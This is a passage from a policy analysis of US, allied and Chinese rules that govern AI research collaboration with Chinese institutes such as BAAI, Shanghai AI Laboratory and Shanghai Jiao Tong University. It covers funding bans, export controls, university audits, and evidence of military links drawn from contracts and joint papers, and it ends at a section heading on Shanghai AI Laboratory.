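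The Department of War's matrix also limits the ban to research that the funding proposal identifies and that the applicant would carry out with a listed body or its employees. A professor with a Pentagon grant for robotics can therefore write a separate safety paper with Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers using her university's own money. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that Congress considered stricter limits in the fiscal 2026 act. A House provision would have kept leaders of defence projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years, and a Senate provision would have barred universities doing Pentagon research from contracts with them. Congress dropped both, extended the existing ban by a year and kept the Pentagon's power to grant waivers case by case.

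Pentagon policy goes further than the listings themselves. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) warns its researchers that the government created its lists under different laws for different purposes, but that research funders can use any of them to add their own restrictions. The Section 1260H list, for example, mainly keeps companies out of Pentagon contracts. According to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), the 2025 matrix referred to four lists and the 2026 matrix refers to 13. The funding ban now applies to all 13, including the Entity List, which names BAAI.

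The Pentagon also requires measures to reduce risk, decided case by case, if a leading member of a proposed project has published with someone at a listed body in the past five years. It checks whether the body is listed when it reviews the proposal, so a 2023 paper with a Fudan colleague required mitigation once the Pentagon had listed Fudan. Under the matrix, co-authorship should not be a reason to reject a proposal.

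The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of university computer science, has taken a similar approach. Its July 2026 letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announces a ban on using NSF grants for work with bodies on 12 lists, as Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* explains. While a grant lasts, its leading researchers may not hold a post at a listed body or take research support from one. NSF planned to introduce these restrictions during fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, but the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page warns that NSF had already begun applying them in some reviews.

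It was unclear in July what NSF meant by collaboration. *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a summary of a Science report by the Chinese news site Guancha, notes that researchers did not know whether a conversation at a conference or a shared byline would count. *General Research Security Requirements*, guidance from RPI, an engineering university in New York State, uses a broad definition that includes co-writing papers that come out of NSF-funded work and sharing software or unpublished results as part of a joint effort. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate would apply a similar ban to all federally funded research.

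### One group, three Chinese partners

Suppose a safety group at an American university has a Pentagon grant and is considering BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University as partners. It wants to attend a dialogue, co-author a paper, share unpublished test code and lend computing time. Suppose also that a search of the Entity List finds neither Shanghai institution.

| Activity | BAAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai Jiao Tong |
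|---|---|---|---|
| Attend a dialogue | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Co-author a paper on Pentagon money | Forbidden | Allowed, if no co-author works for a listed body | Forbidden |
| Co-author a paper on the university's own money | Lawful, but counts in later Pentagon reviews | Lawful | Lawful, but counts in later Pentagon reviews |
| Share unpublished test code, outside any federal grant | Licence needed, unless it comes from fundamental research and the group will publish it | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
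| Lend computing access, outside any federal grant | Likely to need a licence in practice | Depends on the use and the hardware | Depends on the use and the hardware |

At the dialogue, the group can freely discuss risks, policy and published results. Explaining an unpublished technique to someone from BAAI can be an export if the technology is controlled, whether the explanation is spoken or emailed. The group should also be wary of accepting honorary titles. The Pentagon's matrix counts unpaid, visiting and honorary posts as affiliations, so an honorary title from BAAI or Shanghai Jiao Tong would require mitigation in a later review. So would research funding from any Chinese state body, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not listed.

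Which partners the group can write the paper with depends mostly on who funds it. The export rules allow the group to send the manuscript to all three. Only Shanghai AI Laboratory can appear in the Pentagon-funded project, and only if none of its co-authors has a second post at a listed body. If NSF has put its policy into its grant terms, the group also could not use NSF money for a paper with BAAI or Shanghai Jiao Tong.

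The difference between BAAI and the other two is greatest for the test code. The group can usually send ordinary evaluation software to an unlisted Chinese university without a licence, unless it has reason to know that the recipient will put the software to a prohibited military or weapons use. Some cyber tests need a closer look because the United States separately controls certain intrusion software. For BAAI, the group has to choose between publishing the code and applying for a licence it will probably not get. Publishing is often simplest for a test harness, the program that runs the questions and records the answers, but publishing a private question set defeats its purpose.

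Computing time is the hardest case. Commerce has traditionally treated remote use of a computer as a service, not an export of the machine. But any unpublished software that BAAI downloaded from the cluster would be an export, and it is hard to lend a cluster without providing some. In May 2025 Commerce also warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows a customer will train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Commerce's public statement that BAAI built models for defence purposes is less specific, but it would make it hard for a provider to claim it didn't know. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes new controls of 16 November on advanced chips and on some remote access through foreign data centres. A cluster on an American campus is not a foreign data centre,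 but the university would want its lawyers to read the whole rule before lending time to any of the three.

### The university audits

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 American universities to review their academic, financial and research ties to Section 1286 institutions. The Department of War (2026) gave them until the end of the month to report, and made future federal research funding conditional on a full audit and the "termination of problematic partnerships". These demands went well beyond the statutory ban, which concerns only how universities use Pentagon money. *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships* (Hollingsworth, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said that Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were among the 30.

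Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She told Hollingsworth that most of the council's members had moved away from research partnerships with listed institutions after the first list appeared. She also feared that the Pentagon would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list.

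In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the ties it had identified. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions", an average of fewer than three per university, which fits Spreitzer's account that few ties were left to cut. Some of the actions were precautionary and concerned bodies not on the list. The Pentagon praised seven universities for going "above and beyond", so it plainly wanted universities to go further than the list.

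There is no public evidence that any of the 80 actions involved an AI safety institute. The precautionary actions may have been sensible, since an unlisted partner can still be risky. But a university lawyer who read the announcement would learn that the Pentagon rewards institutions for ending lawful relationships, and would have a reason to hesitate before starting one with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

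### Over-compliance

Over-compliance means giving up lawful activity for fear of breaking a rule. The best-known case in this field began in May 2019, when Commerce put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional society that publishes many leading engineering journals, told its editors that Huawei staff could no longer review or edit papers. IEEE feared that showing unpublished manuscripts to Huawei employees would be an illegal export. Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned from IEEE's editorial boards. IEEE asked Commerce for clarification and readmitted the Huawei reviewers in early June, days after excluding them.

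IEEE could correct its mistake quickly because it had a single legal question and Commerce answered it. Universities now face several sets of rules from funders that have some discretion, and they have more to lose. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) points to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from a recipient that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Forgoing one paper does a university very little harm by comparison. Hogan Lovells notes that scientific papers now have many international authors, some of whom contribute very little, and that Pentagon-funded institutions find it hard to keep track of them.

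The University of Illinois urges "extreme caution" before any formal or informal collaboration with a Section 1286 institution or a person affiliated with one. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* tells researchers who have Pentagon funding, or expect to apply for it, to identify and cease "any collaborations" with listed bodies immediately. Read literally, that would include a privately funded safety paper, which the law permits. *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations* (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026) gives milder advice, recommending that universities classify the risks of each relationship, end or change relationships where necessary, and document why the low-risk ones can continue.

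It is hard to measure how much research over-compliance has prevented. Hu cites a report that attributes a 20 per cent fall in joint US-Chinese papers between 2017 and 2024 to security measures. The report comes from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours diplomatic restraint. The pandemic stopped most travel between the two countries during those years, so the measures are unlikely to explain the whole fall. The figures also do not separate work that the rules forbade from work that people abandoned out of caution.

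### Rules in Britain, Canada, the European Union and Australia

Britain has no public equivalent of the Section 1286 list. Its Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires researchers from many countries, including China, to get clearance before working on certain sensitive subjects at a British university. British export controls cover listed military and dual-use technology and can extend to other items meant for military or weapons use, but they largely exempt basic scientific research and public information. Ministers can review acquisitions of sensitive AI technology under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. For most projects, the university decides whether to go ahead, and a government advice team helps it judge the risk. A British group can therefore often work with BAAI in ways that a Pentagon-funded American group cannot, as long as it does not pass on American material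 that needs a licence.

Canada is closer to the American model. Since May 2024, its federal funders have refused grants for work that advances a sensitive technology, including AI, if any researcher on the project is affiliated with, or supported by, a listed research organisation. The list covers institutions with ties to foreign military and security services, and Canada publishes it so that applicants can check in advance.

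The European Union leaves more to its members. In May 2024, the EU Council issued a non-binding recommendation that governments and universities assess the risks of each partnership. The recommendation does not single out any country. The EU's binding rules on dual-use exports exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Its research programme, Horizon Europe, excludes organisations established in China from innovation actions, the projects closest to the market.

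Australia's government can intervene in individual partnerships. Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) reports that the foreign minister ended a joint science college of the Australian National University and Shandong University on national security grounds. The Pentagon had added Shandong University to its list in July.

### China's draft export controls

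China may soon limit what its own institutes can send abroad. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

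The effect on a safety institute would depend on how it shares its work. BAAI could keep publishing papers and would have an easier route for open models. An unpublished model or method could require Beijing's permission if it fell under one of the 23 headings, so a private exchange between an American group and a Chinese institute might need a licence from each government. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign tester could therefore still send questions to a model running in Shanghai and study the answers, even if the laboratory could not hand over the model.

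## Defence and surveillance links in public records and joint papers

The American lists come with almost no evidence, but outsiders can learn much about Chinese institutes from public records. The PLA announces many of its contract awards. Laboratories name their partners on their websites, and scientists name their employers and funders in their papers. In recent years, think tanks, data companies and a US congressional committee have searched these records for links to the Chinese military and police.

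### Shared Labs, Shared Harm

*Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a December 2025 report, examines two state-backed AI institutes, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). Strategy Risks, a company that advises clients on the risks of dealing with China, did the research. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York group that campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for it. The main finding, according to the foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), is that the two institutes have written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020, including scientists at MIT, Stanford and Oxford.

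SAIRI, which Shanghai Jiao Tong University set up in 2018, and Shanghai AI Laboratory are different institutions, so Strategy Risks' findings about one are not evidence about the other.

Lu Jun, who has directed SAIRI since 2020, is a senior scientist from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence conglomerate. CETC built the policing system that helped the authorities in Xinjiang carry out mass detentions. *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), a summary by NTD, a broadcaster critical of Beijing, says that SAIRI also works with the Ministry of Public Security's institute for technical surveillance. In 2024 SAIRI signed contracts with iFlytek and SenseTime, two companies under US sanctions over Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab also partners with CETC, and the Human Rights Foundation counts six PLA institutes among the lab's other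 partners.

Western governments paid for some of the joint work. SAIRI's papers acknowledge funding from the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. Britain's research funder gave $13 million to a University of Bath programme that named Zhejiang Lab as an international partner and worked on gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. The money went to the Western scientists. Strategy Risks argues this is a loophole, because a Chinese laboratory can benefit as a co-author without the checks a grant recipient would face.

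The evidence about the institutes' partners is much stronger than the evidence about the papers. The figure of 3,000 covers every paper with an overseas co-author, whatever its subject. NTD puts the two institutes' total output at 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, so about 27 per cent had a co-author abroad. That share indicates how international the institutes are, but not how much of their research relates to surveillance. Fox News also described the co-authors as "Western researchers", while the sponsor's release used the broader term "overseas researchers".

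Some of the examples are weak. The Human Rights Foundation's release presents AlphaTracker, a joint project with MIT and Johns Hopkins, as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". AlphaTracker is a tool for analysing animal behaviour, which NTD's summary mentions but the release does not. Methods for tracking animals can be applied to people to some extent, but a reader of the release would picture a quite different tool. The release treats medical imaging research at Stanford in the same way, on the grounds that its techniques could be extended to identifying people.

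Strategy Risks argues that the risk comes from the institutes' place in the Chinese security system, not from the subject of any one project. According to Fox News, its researchers think the main problem is that Western universities treat such institutes as ordinary partners. They do not allege covert espionage. This is a reasonable argument against working with an institute whose director comes from CETC. But if the subject of a paper doesn't matter, the examples of alarming technology add nothing to the argument.

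### Grading the links

A foreign partner should react very differently to a missile contract than to a joint paper, though both are military links in some sense. The strongest link is a contract or assignment to develop a weapon or part of one. Any other contract or grant from the armed forces or a defence company comes next, since it shows that the military or the company pays for some of the institute's research. A joint laboratory, a partnership agreement or a director from a defence company shows a standing relationship, but not what the two sides exchange. A researcher with posts at both an institute and a defence contractor can carry knowledge from one to the other. A joint paper is the weakest link, because it shows only that a few people from two institutions once worked together. The same order applies to links with the police and surveillance companies.

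On this scale, Lu Jun's background gives SAIRI a standing relationship with CETC, and Zhejiang Lab has one with six PLA institutes. The 3,000 papers can't be placed on the scale because they link Western scientists to SAIRI and Zhejiang Lab but don't show how either is connected to the military.

Patriotic language on a laboratory's website should not count as evidence of a defence link either. The research organisation RAND examined laboratories of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and found that their sites commonly mention promoting national security or defence in general terms. According to RAND's *Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics*, these references are often a routine show of support for government priorities, which can help a laboratory keep its funding, and are not firm evidence of defence research.

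The PLA's use of an institute's open model is also weak evidence that the institute works for the PLA. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry have built intelligence tools on generative models, including foreign ones. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes PLA researchers adapting Llama, a model from the American company Meta. This does not mean Meta works for the PLA, and the same reasoning applies to BAAI and its open models.

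### Weapons work and military contracts

Among leading civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong has the best-documented link to weapons work. Kharon reported in 2025 that a materials laboratory there developed lightweight parts for a hypersonic glide vehicle between 2011 and 2014. Such vehicles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way to their targets. The PLA stationed observers in the laboratory. Wu Guohua, the lead scientist, said that more than 100 people worked on the project and that it contributed to a successful test in early 2014. In a 2017 paper, he and the laboratory's director, Ding Wenjiang, wrote that they had also produced components for the YJ-21, an anti-ship missile already in mass production.

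During the same years, Shanghai Jiao Tong ran a joint engineering institute with the University of Michigan, and the laboratory's researchers worked with the institute without disclosing their military projects. Kharon drew its account from Chinese journals, interviews, patents, procurement filings and company records, in which words such as "weapon" and "defence" were often missing or disguised. The evidence is strong because much of it comes from the scientists themselves, who were proud of the work, but it concerns magnesium alloys rather than AI.

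There is separate evidence about the university's AI research. Chin (2025) reports in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong published a study in January 2024 of automated "kill webs", networks of weapons that would adjust during a battle at sea. Six days later, the Chinese military announced that the university had won a contract to implement the idea. This puts the university's AI researchers at the top of the scale as well. Chin counts 14 public defence contracts there for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024.

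Fudan's links are less direct. Kharon notes that its School of Microelectronics cites military-civil fusion as a guiding goal, but this alone may be the kind of routine statement RAND warns about. More important, in July 2025 the university held a signing ceremony for strategic cooperation with Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a chip company whose customers include the PLA. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List two months later. Fudan has a standing relationship with a military supplier, which is weaker evidence than a military contract of its own.

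The widest search of procurement records comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the relevant notices, and a person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

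State-owned defence companies won the most valuable contracts, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, worth at least $19.8 million. Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15, one more than in Chin's count, and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. McFaul and colleagues stress that the universities' contracts had clear military applications and were not for basic research.

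Most of the contracts were small. Where the notice gave a value, research institutions received an average of about $161,000 per contract, which might pay for a few researchers for a year or two. CSET also defines AI-related contracts broadly, including drones, virtual reality, data collection and any hardware that might incorporate AI. But the PLA does not publish its classified purchases, and a set of notices from early 2023 is missing, so the true number of contracts is higher.

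CSET's results also show the risk of relying on reputation. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker rates Chinese universities by their defence links. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the tracker rated 14 as medium or low risk and omitted eight. East China Normal University, rated "low", had won five contracts, which a foreign university that checked only the tracker would have missed.

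### What is public about the safety institutes

Among the institutes that do AI safety research, the Academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing has the clearest military link. McFaul and colleagues found that it won five AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. One was for algorithms to process audio, and another was for AI that recognises magnetic anomalies, which CSET thinks is probably for advanced sensing. The institute also holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms.

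The same institute leads one of Beijing's main public laboratories for AI safety. Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* announces that the Institute of Automation heads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. Superalignment means keeping AI systems that are more capable than people under human control, so Western safety researchers would naturally want to visit. Nothing published connects the laboratory's staff to the five contracts, and the institute is large enough that quite different groups may have done the work. A visitor could reasonably ask which groups did it and whether the safety laboratory shares people or computers with them.

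Peng Cheng Laboratory has a standing collaboration with the National University of Defense Technology. MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* reports that the PLA is believed to use the laboratory's cyber range to practise attacks, but does not say who believes this. In support, it cites Fang Binxing, who created the range and is known as the father of China's internet censorship system. Fang has called for using AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable and more secret, which makes offensive use of the range more plausible but does not confirm it. The laboratory's researchers also wrote 556 AI papers with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022, so many researchers there considered it a normal partner.

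The strongest published evidence about Zhejiang Lab is its six partnerships with PLA institutes. In its release, the Human Rights Foundation does not name the institutes or describe what they do with the laboratory. The partnerships could be anything from joint weapons projects to agreements signed years ago that led to nothing.

Little is public about military work at BAAI, but its papers show that some of its researchers also hold posts elsewhere. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has nine co-authors from a BAAI research group, all of whom also had a post at another institution, including three at the Institute of Automation and two at Tsinghua. BAAI evidently draws many of its researchers from institutions that have PLA contracts, so knowledge could easily pass between them. The paper is about what AI can learn from the study of the brain, and it does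 not suggest that any of the nine did military work.

BAAI also produced *A Roadmap for Big Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a long survey of large models. Its contributors include people from Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which both belong to the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of seven universities that do much of the research for China's arms industry. Other contributors came from Columbia, New York University and Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. If contributing to the same paper as Beihang and Harbin made BAAI a military partner, it would make Mila one too. Neither of these papers supports the Commerce Department's claim that BAAI developed models for defence purposes.

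Shanghai AI Laboratory's clearest link is to surveillance, through SenseTime, with which it developed the large language model InternLM2 (Liu, 2024, *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM*). *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists both organisations on its title page, along with Fudan and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. SenseTime is one of the two companies whose 2024 contracts Strategy Risks cited in criticising SAIRI, and building a model together is a closer relationship than writing a paper together. InternLM2 is a general language model rather than a facial recognition system, but anyone who counts links to SenseTime against SAIRI should also count them against Shanghai AI Laboratory.

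McFaul and colleagues mention neither BAAI nor Shanghai AI Laboratory when they discuss the research institutions that supply the PLA. This is only mildly reassuring, because CSET did not look closely at organisations with a single contract and the PLA does not publish everything it buys.

| Institution | Strongest link in these records | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Parts for hypersonic weapons; "kill web" contract | Weapons work |
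| Tsinghua University | Seven AI-related PLA contracts, 2023–24 | Military contract |
| Institute of Automation | Five AI-related PLA contracts, 2023–24 | Military contract |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Collaboration with a PLA university | Standing relationship |
| Zhejiang Lab | Partnerships with six PLA institutes | Standing relationship |
| SAIRI | Director from CETC | Standing relationship |
| Fudan University | Agreement with a chip company that supplies the PLA | Standing relationship, one step removed |
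| BAAI | Researchers with second posts at PLA contractors | Shared posts |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Language model built with SenseTime | Joint development with a surveillance company |

### Counting joint papers

Most of the large numbers in this debate come from databases of scientific papers. One of the more careful counts is *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026), from the Center for Research Security & Integrity (CRSI), an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter rules. The researchers started with more than 200 Chinese laboratories that might do defence research and checked which of them the Chinese government designates as defence laboratories. They then searched for papers from January 2019 to July 2025 with at least one author at such a laboratory and one in the United States. They excluded papers with more than 15 authors because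 two people on a list that long may never have spoken to each other.

Stoff and colleagues found 1,793 papers involving 45 laboratories. Of these, 313 acknowledged federal funding, from grants worth $943.5 million in total. That is about $3 million per paper, far more than most papers cost, because the total includes the full value of each grant, and a large grant may pay for dozens of papers that have nothing to do with China. They call the total an understatement because they could not trace every grant. This is true of the grants' combined value, but the amount spent on the joint research itself must be much smaller than the total.

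The strict definition has exceptions. Central South University's powder metallurgy laboratory produced 285 of the papers, more than any other, yet Stoff and colleagues found no current authoritative source that attaches the words "national defence" to it. They included it because of its record of research for the PLA. That seems sensible, but it means the largest contributor is in the study on the researchers' judgement rather than an official label. Together with two other materials laboratories and one that models nuclear weapons, it produced nearly 37 per cent of the total, so the study is more informative about metals for missiles than about AI.

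The House Select Committee on China has examined research ties much more broadly. Its 2024 report covered partnerships involving Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua. Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and Berkeley ended its partnership with Tsinghua. The committee's 2025 reports, *Fox in the Henhouse* and *Containment Breach*, examined research funded by the Pentagon and the Energy Department respectively. Stoff and colleagues report that more than half of the US-Chinese papers in the committee's surveys, which covered papers crediting the two departments, had a partner in China's defence research and industrial base.

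The committee includes in that base any university that China's defence science agency helps to administer. Stoff and colleagues count at least 58 such civilian universities. The committee's totals would therefore include a paper on crop diseases from any of them. Its case studies are more informative. In one, nitrogen research with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences allegedly led to breakthroughs in high explosives. If this is correct, it would be a rare example of basic research with Americans that contributed to a weapon.

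Commercial counts are larger still. In October 2025 Strider (2025), an American company that sells intelligence on research theft and similar risks, announced more than 100,000 instances of collaboration between American organisations and institutes affiliated with the PLA. Stoff had earlier found about 27,000 joint papers, from January 2019 to January 2025, with institutions that belong to the military or support defence research. The two searches may well cover different years, but so large a gap suggests that the count depends heavily on which institutions are considered military. In Britain, Strider's *Chinese Government Exploiting UK Universities to Advance Military Technology* (2025) puts the number of collaborations at more than 8,000 since 2020. Nearly 400 of these, which deserve more attention than the rest, were papers with a single Chinese military university under US sanctions.

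In another study, Strider (2025) worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that promotes US leadership in AI, to identify 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. They found that 88 had at least one documented tie to the PLA, the defence industry or an organisation under US sanctions. These findings don't establish the announcement's suggestion that the building programme was meant to serve military objectives from the beginning. About nine in ten of the organisations had no documented tie, and a tie to a sanctioned organisation need not be military.

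The German Foreign Office funded the oldest of these studies, MERICS's *AI entanglements*, which counted 36,951 AI papers that researchers in Europe and China wrote together between 2017 and 2022. Almost half had British co-authors. In 16,386 papers, or 44 per cent of the total, a Chinese author worked at an institution that the military controls or has close ties with.

### Testing the counts

The MERICS figure is the closest available thing to a comparison group. By MERICS's definition, 44 per cent of all the joint AI papers in its collection involved military-linked universities. A safety institute with no military ties of its own would therefore very probably have some such papers, so finding a few should hardly change anyone's opinion of an institute. A PLA contract is much better evidence of military ties because most institutes don't have one.

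Strategy Risks chose two institutes with known security ties, Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI, and looked at their papers without comparing them with papers from other institutions. It would surely have found work on tracking and medical imaging at two ordinary Chinese universities too, since these are standard topics in computer vision. Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI may still do an unusually large amount of surveillance research. To find out, researchers would need to randomly sample papers from these institutes and others, and have people classify them without knowing where they came from.

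Joint papers rarely acknowledge direct military funding. MERICS found seven that acknowledged money from China's programme for basic defence research, compared with 1,823 that acknowledged the main civilian programme. Only about half of the papers named a funder, so defence money may be more common than these counts show. But the available figures do not indicate that it pays for a large part of European-Chinese AI research.

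A keyword search for sensitive research cannot distinguish work on making fakes from work on detecting them. MERICS (2023) looked for papers whose keywords suggested military or surveillance uses and whose Chinese authors worked at higher-risk institutions. Its examples of papers possibly useful for Chinese information operations include work on swapping faces in images, generating images and containing rumours in social networks. AI safety researchers work on closely related problems, such as detecting faked videos and stopping false stories from spreading. The list also places Clemson University, which is in South Carolina, in Britain, a small mistake that shows how errors about affiliations get into such data.

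None of these studies counts papers on AI safety separately, so nobody knows how many of the thousands are on that subject. There are probably few, because the examples that investigators single out are about tracking, sensing, metals and explosives, and they would very likely have mentioned a joint paper with a PLA laboratory on controlling advanced AI. But the PLA does buy research that resembles safety work, since armed forces also want reliable AI. McFaul and colleagues describe a contract with Beijing Jiaotong University for a system to analyse the uncertainty of AI trained by trial and error, and to verify its behaviour.

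The counts can also miss real links. Only two of the 45 defence laboratories in the CRSI study had the word "defence" in any English version of their names. Jeffrey Stoff, who led the study, and his colleagues believe the omission is deliberate. A Western university that searched only in English would have had little warning about the other 43. The counts also leave out the practical expertise that Chinese researchers gain from Western colleagues, which Stoff described to Kharon as a bigger danger than anything in the journals.

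### Western laboratories' defence work

Western AI laboratories also work for their armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A Chinese official using the same scale would class all four as institutions with military contracts, like the Institute of Automation but with much larger sums involved. The scale would also cover American universities. MIT's joint optics paper with SAIRI had funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so by this measure the Chinese side was the one working with a military-funded partner.

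Many people in Washington want closer ties between the Pentagon and AI laboratories. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, researchers who studied the PLA's purchases urge the Pentagon to build stronger relationships with the leading AI laboratories and to embed engineers and data scientists. Excluding institutions from AI safety discussions solely because they have military contracts would rule out almost every leading laboratory in both countries.

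Critics of the Chinese institutes reply that the two cases differ in oversight and in use. An American company can refuse military work and argue about it in public. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, but newspapers covered the dispute and courts could hear it. It is very hard to imagine the Institute of Automation refusing the PLA in this way. The uses differ too, because police in Xinjiang used CETC's system to help detain large numbers of people for their ethnicity and religion. Western scientists have good reason not to contribute to that, whatever the Pentagon does.

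The further claim that the Chinese and US armed forces turn to civilian suppliers for different reasons is less convincing. Defense One (2025) sees many similarities between the small firms in CSET's data and Silicon Valley start-ups, but argues that China's reason for using them is very different, citing CSET's finding that most of these suppliers are not under US sanctions. McFaul and colleagues do not say that Beijing chose them for that reason. They describe a government that wants more competition in an inefficient defence industry, and American officials make much the same complaint about their own industry.

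The comparison also matters less to Washington than it may seem. The United States restricts Chinese institutes mainly because it might one day fight the PLA, and that reason would hold even if civilian oversight of the PLA were exemplary. China could give the same reason for restricting American laboratories. Singapore, by contrast, has close relations with both countries and might sensibly ask American and Chinese laboratories the same questions about their military contracts before testing a model with either.

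## State funding, Party oversight and the institutes' independence

Contracts and joint papers show whom an institute has worked with, but not whether it could have refused. That depends on who funds it, who appoints its leaders and how far the Communist Party can direct them. These factors also affect what the institute can promise a foreign partner. If a city government can overrule a director, the director's assurance that private test questions will stay inside the laboratory holds only as long as the city chooses not to intervene.

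### BAAI's claim to be private

When BAAI protested against its American listing in 2025, it called itself a "private non-profit" institution in MLex's translation and "non-governmental, non-profit" in the South China Morning Post's version. Both phrases probably translate *mínbàn* (literally "run by the people"), a legal category in China. A 1998 regulation defines a *mínbàn* non-profit as a body that companies, public institutions, social groups or individuals set up with non-state assets. A supervising department has to approve it before it can register, so a Chinese institute can be registered as private and still have an official supervisor.

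According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the city's science commission and Haidian District launched BAAI in November 2018. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* describes BAAI as central to the city's Zhiyuan Plan, under which it was to use government funding and data to bring universities and companies together.

"Non-profit" is probably accurate, but "private" can describe only BAAI's registration. BAAI was not necessarily lying, since that registration category exists and Chinese readers know what it means. An American reader, however, would wrongly picture something like a charitable foundation.

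The city did not distance itself from BAAI after the listing. Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025) reports that Beijing's mayor, who is also deputy secretary of the city's Party committee, spoke at the opening of BAAI's conference ten weeks later. Mayors often speak at conferences, so this is better evidence that the city favours BAAI than that it controls it.

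The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's draft plan for 2023 to 2025, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, includes "new-type" research institutions among the city's strategic scientific forces, along with universities and leading companies. It also calls for stronger government guidance and technological self-reliance. New-type institutions have state backing but are managed more loosely than ordinary government laboratories. BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory are both institutions of this type.

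The looser management may be real. The Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026) describes long-term funding, long evaluation periods, and more freedom for researchers to choose their subjects and spend their funds. The document promotes the city's own policy and does not mention BAAI by name. Still, a scientist at such an institute could well have more day-to-day freedom than a Western academic who writes a new grant proposal every three years, though she would have much less freedom to refuse something the city badly wanted.

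Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that the Party's increasingly centralised planning apparatus treats artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental work, as a top priority. He also argues that success would tie such systems to Party-state governance. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry backed in 2020. This institute is separate from BAAI but has the same two sponsors. Johnson's argument concerns what the state wants from its institutes and does not establish how often officials interfere with particular projects.

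### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the city

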